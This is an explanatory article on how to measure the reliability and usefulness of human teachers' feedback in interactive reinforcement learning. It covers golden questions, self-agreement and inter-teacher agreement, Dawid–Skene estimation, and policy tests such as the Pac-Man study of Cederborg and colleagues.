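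A reward function also shows how much each mistake matters. In Pac-Man, a needless step loses 1 point, while a move into the ghost loses 500, so approving the move into the ghost is a much worse mistake. Two teachers who are right 90% of the time would get the same C even if one wrongly approved only needless steps and the other only moves into the ghost.

### Correct feedback that differs in usefulness

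Teachers who all pass a set-valued test can still differ in how much they help. Sahni, Harrison and colleagues studied this in *Policy Shaping in Domains with Multiple Optimal Policies* (2016), after a simulated teacher with a single fixed policy had done worse than human teachers in Pac-Man. They used two small grids, each with two equally good paths to the goal. The paths were equivalent in the "blocks" grid, but in the "pits" grid one ran beside pits that the agent could fall into.

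Ten graduate students watched an agent follow the same prepared policies in both grids and gave positive or negative feedback. In interviews afterwards, six said they had preferred the safer path in the pits grid, mostly because it was less dangerous. The other four had no preference, and one of them wanted the agent to know more than one path. Nobody had a preference in the blocks grid. These preferences are self-reported, and the study did not train agents on the students' feedback.

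To measure the effect on learning, Sahni and colleagues used simulated teachers. An all-policies teacher approved moves from any optimal policy. A single-policy teacher approved only moves from one optimal policy, and a single-path teacher commented only on the states along one route. An adaptive teacher was more likely to praise optimal actions that the agent had already tried. In the pits grid, the single-policy and single-path teachers each had safe and risky versions.

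As expected, agents with the safe teachers learned fastest. More surprisingly, agents learned faster with the risky-policy teacher than with the all-policies teacher. Over 1,000 runs, the average reward stayed significantly below optimal until episode 109 with the risky-policy teacher and until episode 177 with the all-policies teacher. With fewer runs, the shortfall would stop being statistically significant sooner, but the comparison between the two teachers is fair because both had the same number of runs. Sahni and colleagues explain that the risky-policy teacher limited its agent's exploration, so that agent learned one route before the other had learned what to do across the whole grid.

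Both teachers praised only optimal moves, so their praise was equally correct, but one teacher's was considerably more useful. An answer key that accepts every optimal move can even rank teachers in the wrong order. If the six students who preferred the safe path pressed "bad" for optimal moves on the risky one, they would lose marks for steering the agent towards the path that was easiest to learn.

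Sticking to one route is not always the best way to teach, though. In a larger blocks grid with wider corridors, the single-path teacher was the slowest of all. Sahni and colleagues suggest that there were too many optimal policies for comments on one path to help much. The best strategy depends on the task, and scoring feedback against an answer key does not identify it.

### Test questions hidden among ordinary ones

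Companies that pay people to label text often can't give them a separate task with a known solution, but they can mix in questions whose answers they know, called gold-standard items or golden questions. The annotator labels everything in the same way, and the company grades only the golden questions.

In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) analyse how to choose golden questions. In one of their models, the annotator pays attention to a share θ of the questions and guesses at random between two answers on the rest. If the correct answer to a golden question is certain, she gets it right with probability θ + (1 − θ)/2. An annotator who gets 70% of such questions right is therefore attentive only 40% of the time.

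The answers need to be certain because people legitimately disagree about many pieces of text. If attentive annotators prefer the first answer 60% of the time and inattentive ones pick it 50% of the time, the gap between them is 10 percentage points, compared with 50 on a question with a certain answer. Telling an attentive annotator from an inattentive one would then take at least 25 times as many questions. Golden questions should also have a similar format to the ordinary ones. If 50 of 1,000 comparisons are golden and an annotator recognises them all, she can score 100% by answering those carefully and guessing the other 950.

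The problem is harder when pay depends on the test, because the annotator knows the terms when she decides how hard to work. In the payment scheme that Liu and colleagues study, the company pays a basic wage and adds a bonus if she passes. As the number n of golden questions grows, the company's result approaches what it could achieve by controlling her effort directly, but the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). Going from 25 questions to 100 cuts the gap by a factor of about 2.4. If her effort were fixed, the error rate of an ordinary statistical test would fall exponentially with n.

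Liu and colleagues tested golden questions with paid participants on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting people to studies. The questions revealed the annotators' behaviour better than instructed manipulation checks, which are survey items with an instruction to pick a particular answer. However, the team used a reward model to choose the golden questions, so a systematic error in that model could end up in the answer key.

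### Carrying the estimate to a new task

A score on a solved task is valuable mainly because it may also hold for an unsolved one. For comparisons, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, add a rationality coefficient β to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the probability of picking the first clip is

e^(βR₁) / (e^(βR₁) + e^(βR₂))

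At β = 0 the teacher chooses at random, and the larger β is, the more reliably she picks the better clip. To estimate her β, the designer gives her a known reward function to pursue, collects her choices and finds the β that makes them most probable. If she picks the better clip in 15 of 20 pairs whose clips are 1 point apart, the best fit is β = ln 3, or about 1.1. The model then predicts that she will be right 90% of the time when the clips are 2 points apart and 63% of the time when they are half a point apart.

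Ghosal and colleagues tested the method on seven people in a grid world. Each person gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The learner estimated β from the feedback on four of the functions and used that estimate to infer the fifth. This worked better than assuming β = 1 for demonstrations, which slippery controls made difficult. For comparisons it was no worse, because people made few mistakes. The result is encouraging, but the study was small, and only the goal changed between calibration and test.

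Overestimating a teacher does more harm than underestimating her. Suppose she mistakenly picks a clip that is 1 point worse. Under the true reward function, this choice has a probability of 0.27 if the learner assumes β = 1, but only 0.05 if it assumes β = 3. The learner that assumes β = 3 therefore treats the mistake as strong evidence against the true reward function. For this reason, Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low estimate when in doubt. However, Griffith and colleagues found that an agent that trusts good feedback too little gains almost nothing from it. A designer who has seen 14 correct signals out of 20 could reasonably set C at 0.6, but setting it at 0.5 would make the agent ignore all the feedback.

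Calibration can also correct a teacher's labels. *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings* (Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay, 2021) describes MIND MELD, a system that does this in a driving simulator. A teacher turns a steering wheel to show what a car should have done, and a planning program calculates the correct angle at every moment of twelve recorded drives. A neural network compares the teacher's angles with the correct ones and learns each teacher's habits, such as turning too far or reacting late. It then predicts how far each new label is from the correct one. With 34 participants, the corrected labels were 63% better than the originals on a drive not used in training.

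The method assumes that people's habits carry over from one task to another and that each task has one optimal solution. The second assumption has the same problem as using a single reference policy. As Schrum and colleagues note, one person may prefer the scenic route and another the fastest. If the planner computes only the shortest path, the network will correct a preference for the scenic route as if it were a steering error.

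### When the estimate does not carry over

Tasks with known answers are often easier than the tasks that matter. This is especially true of golden questions, because questions with certain answers are usually easy. Difficulty has a large effect on how often people make mistakes. Anderson and colleagues found that features of a chess position predicted errors better than the player's skill or the time available. With β = 1, a teacher is right 95% of the time on test pairs that are 3 points apart, but only 62% of the time on ordinary pairs that are half a point apart. The designer could solve this by carrying over β instead of C if he knew how far apart the ordinary pairs were, but he is collecting the labels to find that out.

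Some biases also make the estimate of β depend on the goal. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the fitted β varied between reward functions when teachers were too optimistic about chance events, and fitting it was no better than assuming β = 1. The fitted β was similar for every reward function when teachers instead cared too little about later rewards. Real teachers also have to adopt a goal that the designer has chosen, and they may judge less carefully, or differently, when the goal is not their own.

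Errors that cluster in a few states may also not show up in an average. The students who recommended actions in Mountain Car were least accurate in the middle of the state space, where the optimal action changes and a late recommendation is therefore wrong. Suppose a teacher gives 90 signals elsewhere with 98% accuracy and 10 in the middle with 60% accuracy. Her overall C is 0.94. If she approves a move in the middle twice, policy shaping gives it a 0.996 probability of being good, but her 60% accuracy there implies only 0.69. Estimating C separately for each region would help, but 10 signals are too few to estimate it well.

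A teacher's reliability can also change during a session, so Metz and colleagues (*RLHF-Blender*) doubt that one calibration at the start is enough and propose mixing in items with known answers throughout. Suppose one item in ten is known and a teacher's reliability drops from 0.9 to 0.6. She will get about 12 of the next 20 known items right instead of 18, but by then she will have given 180 other signals at the lower reliability. More frequent checks would catch the drop sooner, but she would spend more of her time on questions the designer can already answer.

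## Checking consistency and agreement between teachers

A designer who has no correct answers to check feedback against can still compare signals by asking one teacher the same question twice, or by asking several teachers about the same behaviour. Both checks work on recorded clips, so they don't require training an agent first.

Recordings seem to be a fair substitute for live teaching. In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) had students give feedback to an agent playing Tetris. Some students knew the agent was learning from them, while others believed they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents learned to play about equally well.

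### Asking the same teacher twice

Suppose a teacher judges some clips with two buttons and later judges them again without realising it. If her errors are independent and her reliability C stays the same, her two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of agreement is

A = C² + (1 − C)²

A teacher with reliability C = 0.9 gives the same answer to a repeated question 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The designer can estimate C from the agreement rate A using C = (1 ± √(2A − 1)) / 2, but an agreement rate of 82% fits both C = 0.9 and C = 0.1. The second solution is the inverse teacher discussed earlier, whom the designer cannot rule out by repeating questions.

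If a teacher isn't watching and presses "correct" at random 90% of the time, her two answers will also agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. The designer can catch her by checking how often she uses each button. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, uses these rates to calculate the agreement expected by chance, subtracts it from the observed agreement, and divides by the largest possible value of that difference. Her kappa is 0, while a teacher who agrees with herself 82% of the time and uses both buttons equally has a kappa of (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64.

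Neither calculation detects a mistake that the teacher repeats. Suppose she misjudges 20% of the clips because she misunderstands how the ghost moves, and she also hits the wrong button 10% of the time, equally often on all clips. She still agrees with herself 82% of the time, but her C is only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. If she stopped hitting the wrong button, she would agree with herself 100% of the time but still misjudge 20% of the clips.

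Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tried this check in *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* with 90 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants watched 200 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The last 100 clips were the same as the first 100, but the participants didn't know this, and three robotics experts in a pilot study didn't notice.

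The last column of the table shows how often someone would agree with herself if she picked every answer at random with equal probabilities.

| Feedback | Average self-agreement | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" or "bad" | 76.3% | 50% |
| Score from 0 to 10, exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| Score within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| Score within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

Scores look much less consistent than button presses if only exact matches count, but the difference disappears with a tolerance of 2 points. This tolerance doesn't seem too generous, since random scores spread evenly over the scale would agree 40% of the time, less often than random button presses. People rarely use a whole scale evenly, though, so the true chance level for scores is probably higher.

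If independent slips caused all the disagreement, 76.3% agreement would correspond to a C of about 0.86. However, some of the disagreement came from changing standards. Between the two halves, 74 of the 90 participants changed their average feedback by more than about 10%, and 48 of them became more generous. The change was statistically significant for 15 of the 45 people who pressed buttons and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. Slips at a constant rate would have left the averages roughly unchanged.

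Lower consistency did not make the scores less useful. Yu and colleagues compared scores and button presses with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate, such as the value of each action, and found no significant difference in how well the two kinds of feedback correlated with them. They also built a filter called STEADY, which sorts a teacher's scores into a high group and a low group, keeps the groups as far apart as possible, and weights each score by its place in its group. Agents trained on the filtered scores earned 4.22 points more on average than agents trained on button presses, on a task where totals could range from −50 to 14. Agents trained on the raw scores did no better than those trained on button presses.

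### Working out reliability from three teachers

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo judge the same clips with two buttons. Ann and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement is

A = C_Ann × C_Ben + (1 − C_Ann)(1 − C_Ben)

The algebra is easier if we replace each C with θ = 2C − 1, which is 1 for a teacher who is always right, 0 for one who guesses and −1 for one who is always wrong. The formula then becomes 2A − 1 = θ_Ann × θ_Ben.

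| Pair | Agreement | 2A − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | 74% | 0.48 |
| Ann and Cleo | 58% | 0.16 |
| Ben and Cleo | 56% | 0.12 |

If we multiply the two values that involve Ann and divide by the one that doesn't, Ben's and Cleo's θs cancel, leaving θ_Ann² = 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. Ann's θ is therefore 0.8, Ben's is 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6, and Cleo's is 0.16 / 0.8 = 0.2. Converting back gives reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, without anyone knowing the right answer to any clip. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) builds an estimator on this formula. For each person, it uses the pair of colleagues whose answers are most strongly related.

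The square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8, which would make the reliabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 and leave every agreement unchanged. *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists the usual ways to rule out this flipped solution. The designer can assume that everyone's C is at least 0.5, that the average C is, or that one particular person's is. The last assumption is the easiest to check, because it only requires testing one teacher on a solved task.

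With more than two possible answers, the flip can disappear. *Vector Prism* (2025) gives the agreement formula for k answers. If all wrong answers are equally likely, the second term becomes (1 − C_Ann)(1 − C_Ben) / (k − 1). Two teachers who are always wrong agree every time when there are two buttons, as perfect teachers do, but only half the time when there are three. In less extreme cases, the designer also needs to check how often three teachers all agree. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) proves that three informative judges are then enough to determine the reliabilities without assuming who is better than chance. Its judges are language models, but the proof does not depend on that.

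Comparing two teachers is not enough to work out how accurate each one is. If Ann and Ben agree 74% of the time, we only know that their θ values (twice each teacher's accuracy, minus one) multiply to 0.48. They could be right 90% and 80% of the time, or 74% and 100%. Adding a third teacher who guesses at random doesn't help, because she agrees with Ann and Ben half the time however accurate they are.

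Two teachers are sometimes enough if the designer has two groups of clips. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows how this works even when each teacher has one error rate for good moves and another for bad ones. In each group, the designer can observe how often Ann approves, how often Ben approves and how often both do, which gives six numbers. The six unknowns are each teacher's two error rates and the share of good moves in each group. The designer can solve for them if the share of good moves differs between the groups, the error rates stay the same, and both teachers approve good moves more often than bad ones. Clips from a beginner and from a well-trained agent would be a natural choice for the two groups.

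The estimates can be very imprecise. With 100 clips, the 56% agreement between Ben and Cleo has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. If they had agreed on 61 clips, Ann's estimated reliability would have been 0.80 instead of 0.9. If they had agreed on 51, her θ² would have been 3.84, which is impossible. Most of the imprecision comes from Cleo, because her answers carry little information. According to the guarantee Bonald and Combes prove for their method, replacing her with someone as good as Ben would reduce the number of clips needed for a precise estimate about ninefold. If each person judged only a random half of the clips, they would need four times as many, since any two people would share only a quarter of them. Teachers who train separate agents may share hardly any situations.

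### From reliable teachers to reliable signals

These estimates also help to judge individual signals, which is harder than judging teachers. Suppose Ann presses "correct" for a move, Ben and Cleo press "bad", and the move was equally likely to be good or bad beforehand. Ann's signal multiplies the odds that the move is good by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, while Ben's and Cleo's divide them by 4 and 1.5. The resulting odds are 9 / (4 × 1.5) = 1.5, so the probability that Ann is right is 0.6, compared with 0.9 from her signal alone.

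In a simple majority vote, Ben and Cleo would outvote Ann here. The majority would be right on 87.6% of all clips, compared with 90% for Ann alone. Majority votes are even less accurate when teachers share a bias. If each of three teachers independently approves 60% of bad moves, the majority approves about 65% of them.

The Dawid–Skene method, published in 1979 for combining doctors' records of their patients, is the standard way to estimate answers and reliabilities together. It alternates between two steps. It uses the current reliabilities to calculate how probable each answer is for each item, then uses those probabilities to re-estimate how often each person is right. A common starting point is the majority vote. Ann agrees with the majority on 88% of the clips, Ben on 86% and Cleo on 70%. These figures are too high for Ben and Cleo because each person's own vote helps form the majority.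 Later rounds give Ann's vote more weight, and the estimates gradually approach 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.

*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes a version that picks the single most likely answer for each item before updating the reliabilities. In this example, the answers and reliabilities would stop changing after the first round. With reliabilities of 88%, 86% and 70%, Ben and Cleo together still outweigh Ann.

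In its general form, the method estimates, for each possible right answer, how often a person gives each of the wrong ones. This requires L(L − 1) numbers per person when there are L possible answers (*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, 2014). That is 2 for a pair of buttons but 90 for a ten-point scale, too many to estimate from a short session. The simplest version uses one number per person, the same C that policy shaping uses.

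### When teachers share a mistake

All of these methods assume that, given the right answer, people make mistakes independently of one another. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this assumption a simplification of reality that has nevertheless proved very useful. The assumption fails when teachers learn from the same misleading instructions or watch from the same bad camera angle.

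Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo all misunderstand the ghost in the same way and are therefore wrong about the same 20% of the clips. They press the button they intend to press 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. Their agreements are still 74%, 58% and 56%, and the calculation still gives 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, but their true reliabilities are 0.74, 0.68 and 0.56. The method has measured how often each person's button press matches their shared belief.

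The results can be even more misleading if only some teachers make the same mistakes. Suppose three people each have a C of 0.7, but Ann and Ben sit together and always press the same button, while Cleo works alone. Ann and Ben agree 100% of the time, and each agrees with Cleo 58% of the time. The formula gives Ann and Ben reliabilities of 1 and Cleo only 0.58, hardly better than chance, even though all three have the same C.

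A fourth independent teacher, Dan, would reveal the copying. If his C is also 0.7, calculating Ann's reliability from Cleo and Dan gives 0.7, while calculating it from Ben and Cleo gives 1. If the teachers' errors were independent, the two results would differ only by sampling error. This test works only because Cleo and Dan don't share Ann and Ben's mistakes. A misconception that every teacher holds produces no contradictions, so hiring more teachers who hold it won't reveal it.

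### Estimating reliability while an agent learns

Policy shaping requires the value of C in advance and assumes a single teacher. Several systems remove both restrictions. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021) estimates each person's reliability as feedback arrives, and *Multi-trainer Interactive Reinforcement Learning System* (2022) combines several people's "good" and "bad" verdicts into a reward.

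*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends policy shaping. Much like Dawid–Skene, its method alternates between estimating which action is best in each state and estimating how reliable each teacher is. It starts from the agent's current policy, so what the agent has learned from the game's rewards also counts as evidence about the teachers. After each game, the agent requests feedback on the moves it is least sure of.

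The first test of the reliability estimates used the small Pac-Man game, with simulated teachers whose true C was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. Agents that always assumed 0.8 did poorly when this was wrong, while agents that estimated C did well at all four values. The best result came from assuming 0.8 when it was true, so a designer who already knows C should use it rather than estimate it. The game's rewards probably contributed to the good results at 0.4 and 0.2, since agreement alone cannot distinguish an inverse teacher from a reliable one.

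In the full experiments, four simulated teachers had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. In Pac-Man, the area under the learning curve was 547 without feedback, 632 when the agent asked about random moves and 661 when it asked about uncertain ones. In a taxi-driving game, the figures were 201, 209 and 210. Erskine and colleagues also used five teachers in a simulator of type 1 diabetes, where the agent chooses insulin doses. A simulated adult's blood sugar stayed in the target range for 60.6% of the training time without feedback, 80.4% when the agent asked questions at random and 88.6% when it chose what to ask about. For a simulated child, the figures were 36.7%, 49.5% and 54.4%.

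These gains don't show how much the reliability estimates contributed, because no agent in the full experiments received the same feedback without using the estimates. The simulated teachers also made random, independent mistakes, as the method assumes. The agent's prior treated each teacher as if she had already given 90 right signals and 10 wrong ones. This favours the interpretation in which teachers are mostly right, but it makes a bad teacher hard to detect. Even if the agent knew every right answer, a teacher with a C of 0.3 would have to give about 200 signals before the agent's estimate of her C fell to 0.5.

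### Teachers who disagree without being wrong

Real people also differ in what they choose to reward. In *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies*, Georgiou, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 36 people to score a robot from 1 to 10 as it played the card game Set. On each board of twelve cards, the robot had to find the only set of three that were all the same or all different in each of four features: number, shape, colour and fill.

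Everyone gave partial credit for failed attempts, but for different reasons. Nine people considered only how many of the chosen cards belonged to the solution, seven considered only how many features satisfied the rule, and twenty considered both. Suppose the robot picks two cards from the solution and a third that breaks the rule on every feature. Someone who counts cards will prefer this to three wrong cards that satisfy the rule on three features, while someone who counts features will prefer the three wrong cards. Both are sensible ways to score a failure, and both give the correct solution the highest score.

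Georgiou and colleagues then fitted a simple formula to each person's scores, used it to label ten million smaller boards, and trained a separate neural network on each set of labels. Because a formula always gives the same board the same score, each network learned from perfectly consistent feedback. On new boards, the networks found the solution between 3.2% and 100% of the time, with an average of 62.9%. People's familiarity with machine learning, AI or the game made no significant difference, although the groups were small.

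An agreement check would not have predicted these results, because it favours the most common strategy and doesn't measure which strategy teaches this network better. The nine people who counted cards would have supported one another's ratings, and the seven who counted features would probably have looked less reliable. Agreement checks have the same problem when annotators compare answers from language models, because many of the questions have no single right answer.

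### Feedback that depends on what the learner did before

One person can also give different feedback on the same behaviour at different times. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, examined scores that 50 people had given agents in real time in three video games. They used an image-recognition network to map short clips so that similar ones lay close together, then coloured each clip by its score. For most evaluators, neighbouring clips had very different scores. In one person's feedback, they found nearly identical clips from different times that had received very different scores.

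They suggest that standards rise during training, so that people reward exploration at first but later expect the agent to reach its goal. The maps are consistent with this, but they would look much the same if the scores were noisy. The maps also give a visual impression rather than a measurement, and two similar clips may have followed very different events.

Ji and Chen provide better evidence. They compared only scores given within five seconds of each other, turning each pair into a preference and treating differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties. With feedback from the 15 evaluators who had done best on cognitive tests, this produced better agents in all three games than learning from the raw scores. Without the five-second limit, the agents did worse, which suggests that people's standards are steadier over short periods. With feedback from all 50 people, the method fell slightly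 behind raw scores in one game. Agents did best in every game when 50 reward models, one fitted to each person, voted on every pair.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) directly tested how a learner's earlier behaviour affects the feedback people give. They asked people to teach a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. Participants rated each step on a slider from −50 (labelled as a mild electric shock) to 50 (labelled as praise and treats). Participants also heard that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and saw examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them but took a detour, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

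Each dog walked to the goal three times. It behaved as described on the first two walks, but on the third, every dog took the detour. The experimenters compared the ratings for the first step of that walk, when all participants saw the same action in the same place.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

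All three results differed significantly from zero. The ratings for the bad dog also differed significantly from those for the other two dogs, which did not differ significantly from each other. The praise for the formerly bad dog would count as a mistake under an answer key based on the shortest route, but its owners were praising a real improvement.

MacGlashan and colleagues, who introduced the COACH algorithm, propose that people judge an action by how much better or worse it is than what the learner usually does, which they call its advantage. Suppose the detour is worth 60 points, crossing the green squares 20 and the best route 100. The detour then has an advantage of +40 for the bad dog, 0 for the alright dog and −40 for the good dog. This is a sensible way to teach because it always points the learner towards something better than its current behaviour.

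The explanation fits the change of sign but not all the numbers. The alright dog behaved as usual and should have received ratings near zero, yet its average was the lowest of the three. Perhaps people lost patience with a dog that had ignored two rounds of feedback. The experiment also compared different people, so it doesn't show how much one person's ratings would change as their dog improved.

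The amount of feedback may also depend on the learner's behaviour. In a second Tetris experiment by Knox and colleagues, some agents were designed to play worse when their teachers gave less feedback. Among teachers whose agents eventually played well, those with such agents gave somewhat more feedback than those whose agents always played their best, but the difference was only marginally significant. There was no difference across all participants.

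Consistency checks are less reliable when feedback depends on the learner's current policy. If a designer shows Ann the same detour once after several bad walks and once after several good ones, her answers may differ even if she makes no mistakes. Estimating reliability from two teachers and two groups of clips is also risky, because the method requires the same error rates in both groups, and people may judge a move differently when a beginner makes it.

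The designer can reduce the problem by keeping the context the same when repeating clips, and by repeating some within a minute and others much later. Random slips would make a teacher equally inconsistent after either delay. If Ann agrees with herself 90% of the time after a minute but only 70% after half an hour, her standards have probably changed, and treating the difference as a lower C would discard feedback that was right when she gave it.

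## Testing the policies that the feedback produces

Teachers can be consistent, agree with one another and still teach badly. A policy test measures directly how useful their feedback is: a designer trains an agent on the feedback and measures how well the agent performs. The designer needs a way to score the agent, such as the points in a game, but doesn't need a correct answer for each signal.

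A fair policy test takes six steps:

1. Show every teacher the same recorded behaviour. Otherwise, one teacher may produce a better agent only because she saw more informative games.
2. Choose the learner and its settings before looking at the feedback, and use them for every feedback set.
3. Train the learner many times on each set, because luck affects every run.
4. Train it without feedback too, to find out what it achieves alone.
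5. Decide whether to score the finished agent or its performance throughout training.
6. Compare the scores with error bars that reflect the number of teachers, not just the number of training runs.

In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) had 51 people each train a Tetris agent by feedback alone, for as long as they liked over a week. Some people saw a graph of their agent's uncertainty, some saw a graph of the lines it had cleared, and the rest saw neither. The experimenters saved each agent's policy every 200 moves and later had each saved policy play 20 games without its teacher.

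People who saw the uncertainty graph gave almost five times as much feedback as those who saw no graph, but their finished agents cleared 645 lines per game, compared with 927. Agents whose teachers saw the number of lines cleared averaged 1,242. These differences were not statistically significant. Even if they had been, we couldn't tell whether the groups differed in judgement, because each teacher watched her own agent, and a good agent reaches positions that a bad one never reaches.

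### Twenty-six Pac-Man teachers

Cederborg and colleagues avoided this problem by showing 26 volunteers the same Pac-Man videos. The experimenters made the videos by playing the game themselves, winning some games and losing others. Pac-Man stood still for a moment after each move, which gave the volunteers time to press "c" for a correct action, press "b" for a bad one, or stay silent.

Each teacher played the game for five minutes, practised on one video, and then judged two five-minute videos, one for each of two small boards (boards 2 and 3). Nobody had yet told the teachers what silence meant. The experimenters then told 13 teachers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other 13 that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. They balanced the two groups for skill at the game, amount of feedback and share of positive feedback. Everyone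 then judged the same two videos again, mirrored from left to right so that the games looked new.

A simulated teacher, the oracle, judged the same moves by comparing them with one policy that Q-learning had found and that always won. The oracle approved moves that matched this policy and disapproved of the others, but gave no feedback on moves that Q-learning had not tried while finding the policy.

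The learner used policy shaping with C = 0.7 for every teacher. The experimenters had tuned its other settings without feedback, so the settings did not favour a particular group. They ran 30 training runs with each person's feedback on each board, and 100 with the oracle and with no teacher. Each run lasted 1,000 games. The table gives the average score over those games, with the published 95% confidence intervals.

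| Feedback | Runs per board | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 100 | 426 ± 2.29 | 354 ± 7.17 |
| Oracle | 100 | 444 ± 1.98 | 372 ± 5.33 |
| People, no instruction about silence | 780 | 462 ± 1.08 | 413 ± 3.99 |
| People, "silence means good" | 390 | 447 ± 1.76 | 371 ± 5.32 |
| People, "silence means bad" | 390 | 459 ± 1.77 | 410 ± 5.56 |

Winning a game is worth about 1,000 points more than dying. People without instructions about silence added 36 points on board 2, which is equivalent to about 36 more wins in 1,000 games. The oracle added half as many points.

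### Why the oracle lost

Cederborg and colleagues had expected the oracle to perform best. When they looked through its feedback, they found that it had rejected moves that led to a win by a different route from its own. At C = 0.7, one "bad" reduces a new agent's chance of choosing a move from 25% to 17%, so the agent tries a good route a third less often. The oracle was still better than no teacher because it was right in the most dangerous situations, where only one move would escape the ghost.

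The suggested explanation, that people recognised several ways to win, is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from other explanations. The oracle may also have been silent about more moves than people were. Accepting more routes does not always help. In the grids that Sahni and colleagues later studied, a simulated teacher who approved every optimal move sometimes taught more slowly than one who stuck to a single policy. An oracle that accepted every winning move in the same videos would have been a better test.

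Each board also had only one oracle policy to compare people with. Its 100 runs show how much luck affected learning from that policy's verdicts, but not how much the result would change with a different winning policy. The comparison therefore shows only that people beat this particular oracle.

### Scoring the whole of training or only the end

Every agent on these boards eventually played optimally, so the final score would have been the same with the best feedback, the worst feedback or none. Cederborg and colleagues therefore used the learning-curve score, which is the average score over all of training.

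Suppose two agents each score 0 until they learn to win and 500 in every game after that. If one learns after 100 games and the other after 200, their averages over 1,000 games are 450 and 400, though both finish with a score of 500. Over 10,000 games, the averages would be 495 and 490, so a learning-curve score such as this average means little unless we know how long training lasted.

The learning curve also shows problems that disappear by the end. On board 3, some agents learned to grab the pellet in the centre too early, which brought an immediate reward but sometimes let the ghost trap them. A few picked up this habit late and didn't settle on a good policy until about game 750.

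A final score is more useful when the agents end up at different levels, as they can when they learn from feedback alone and have no game score to correct their mistakes. The final score and the learning-curve score can then rank feedback sets differently. Suppose one feedback set takes an agent to 400 points after 100 games, another takes an agent to 500 after 300 games, and both agents stay at those levels. If both score 0 before that, their averages over 1,000 games are 360 and 350. The first set has the better learning-curve score, but the second is better for anyone who plans to use the finished agent. Once the agents are trained, reporting both scores takes no extra work.

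### Counting teachers instead of runs

The interval of ±1.08 for people on board 2 is too narrow for drawing conclusions about people in general. It comes from the usual formula, 1.96 × σ / √n, where σ is the standard deviation of the scores (15.4) and n is the number of runs (780). But those runs used feedback from only 26 people. If a teacher misunderstands the ghost, all 30 runs with her feedback contain the same mistake.

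The main result holds even in the worst case, where all the variation lies between teachers and repeating a run adds no information. In that case, n is 26 and the interval is ±5.9, much smaller than the 18-point lead over the oracle. On board 3, the worst-case interval is ±22 and the lead is 41 points.

The real interval is probably somewhat narrower. The oracle's scores on board 2 had a standard deviation of 10.1, and since its feedback never changed, that variation came from luck in training. If luck affected agents with human teachers equally, differences between teachers had a standard deviation of √(15.4² − 10.1²) = 11.6, which gives an interval of about ±4.5. With 300 runs per teacher instead of 30, the interval would stay at about ±4.5, and with only three it would be ±5.0. Recruiting four times as many teachers would halve the interval. With a fixed computing budget, it is therefore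 better to recruit more teachers and do fewer runs for each.

The effect of the instructions is less certain. Teachers who were told that silence meant "bad" did better than those who were told it meant "good", by 12 points on board 2 and 39 on board 3. The worst-case intervals are ±14 and ±42, so both include zero. Removing the estimated effect of luck narrows them to ±11 and ±37, which barely exclude zero.

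Tiredness could also have made the later feedback worse, because everyone did the open-ended condition first. Tiredness alone would probably have affected both groups, but the "silence means bad" scores were only 3 points below the open-ended scores on each board, while the "silence means good" scores were 15 and 42 points below. Comparing each teacher's second score with her own first score would be a more precise test, since it removes stable differences between people.

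A good average can also hide bad teachers. By the same calculation, the standard deviation between teachers on board 3 was about 50 points, and their average was 59 points above no teacher. If their scores followed a normal distribution, about three of the 26 teachers trained agents that did worse than agents with no teacher. Repeated runs can help identify these teachers, since thirty runs would determine the score of one teacher's feedback on board 3 to within about 10 points.

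### What silence reveals about the test

Teachers were silent after about 30% of moves. Cederborg and colleagues used the feedback from the open-ended condition to train agents that interpreted silence in different ways. Agents that treated silence as approval learned faster on both boards. All the agents received the same signals, so the improvement came entirely from how they interpreted silence.

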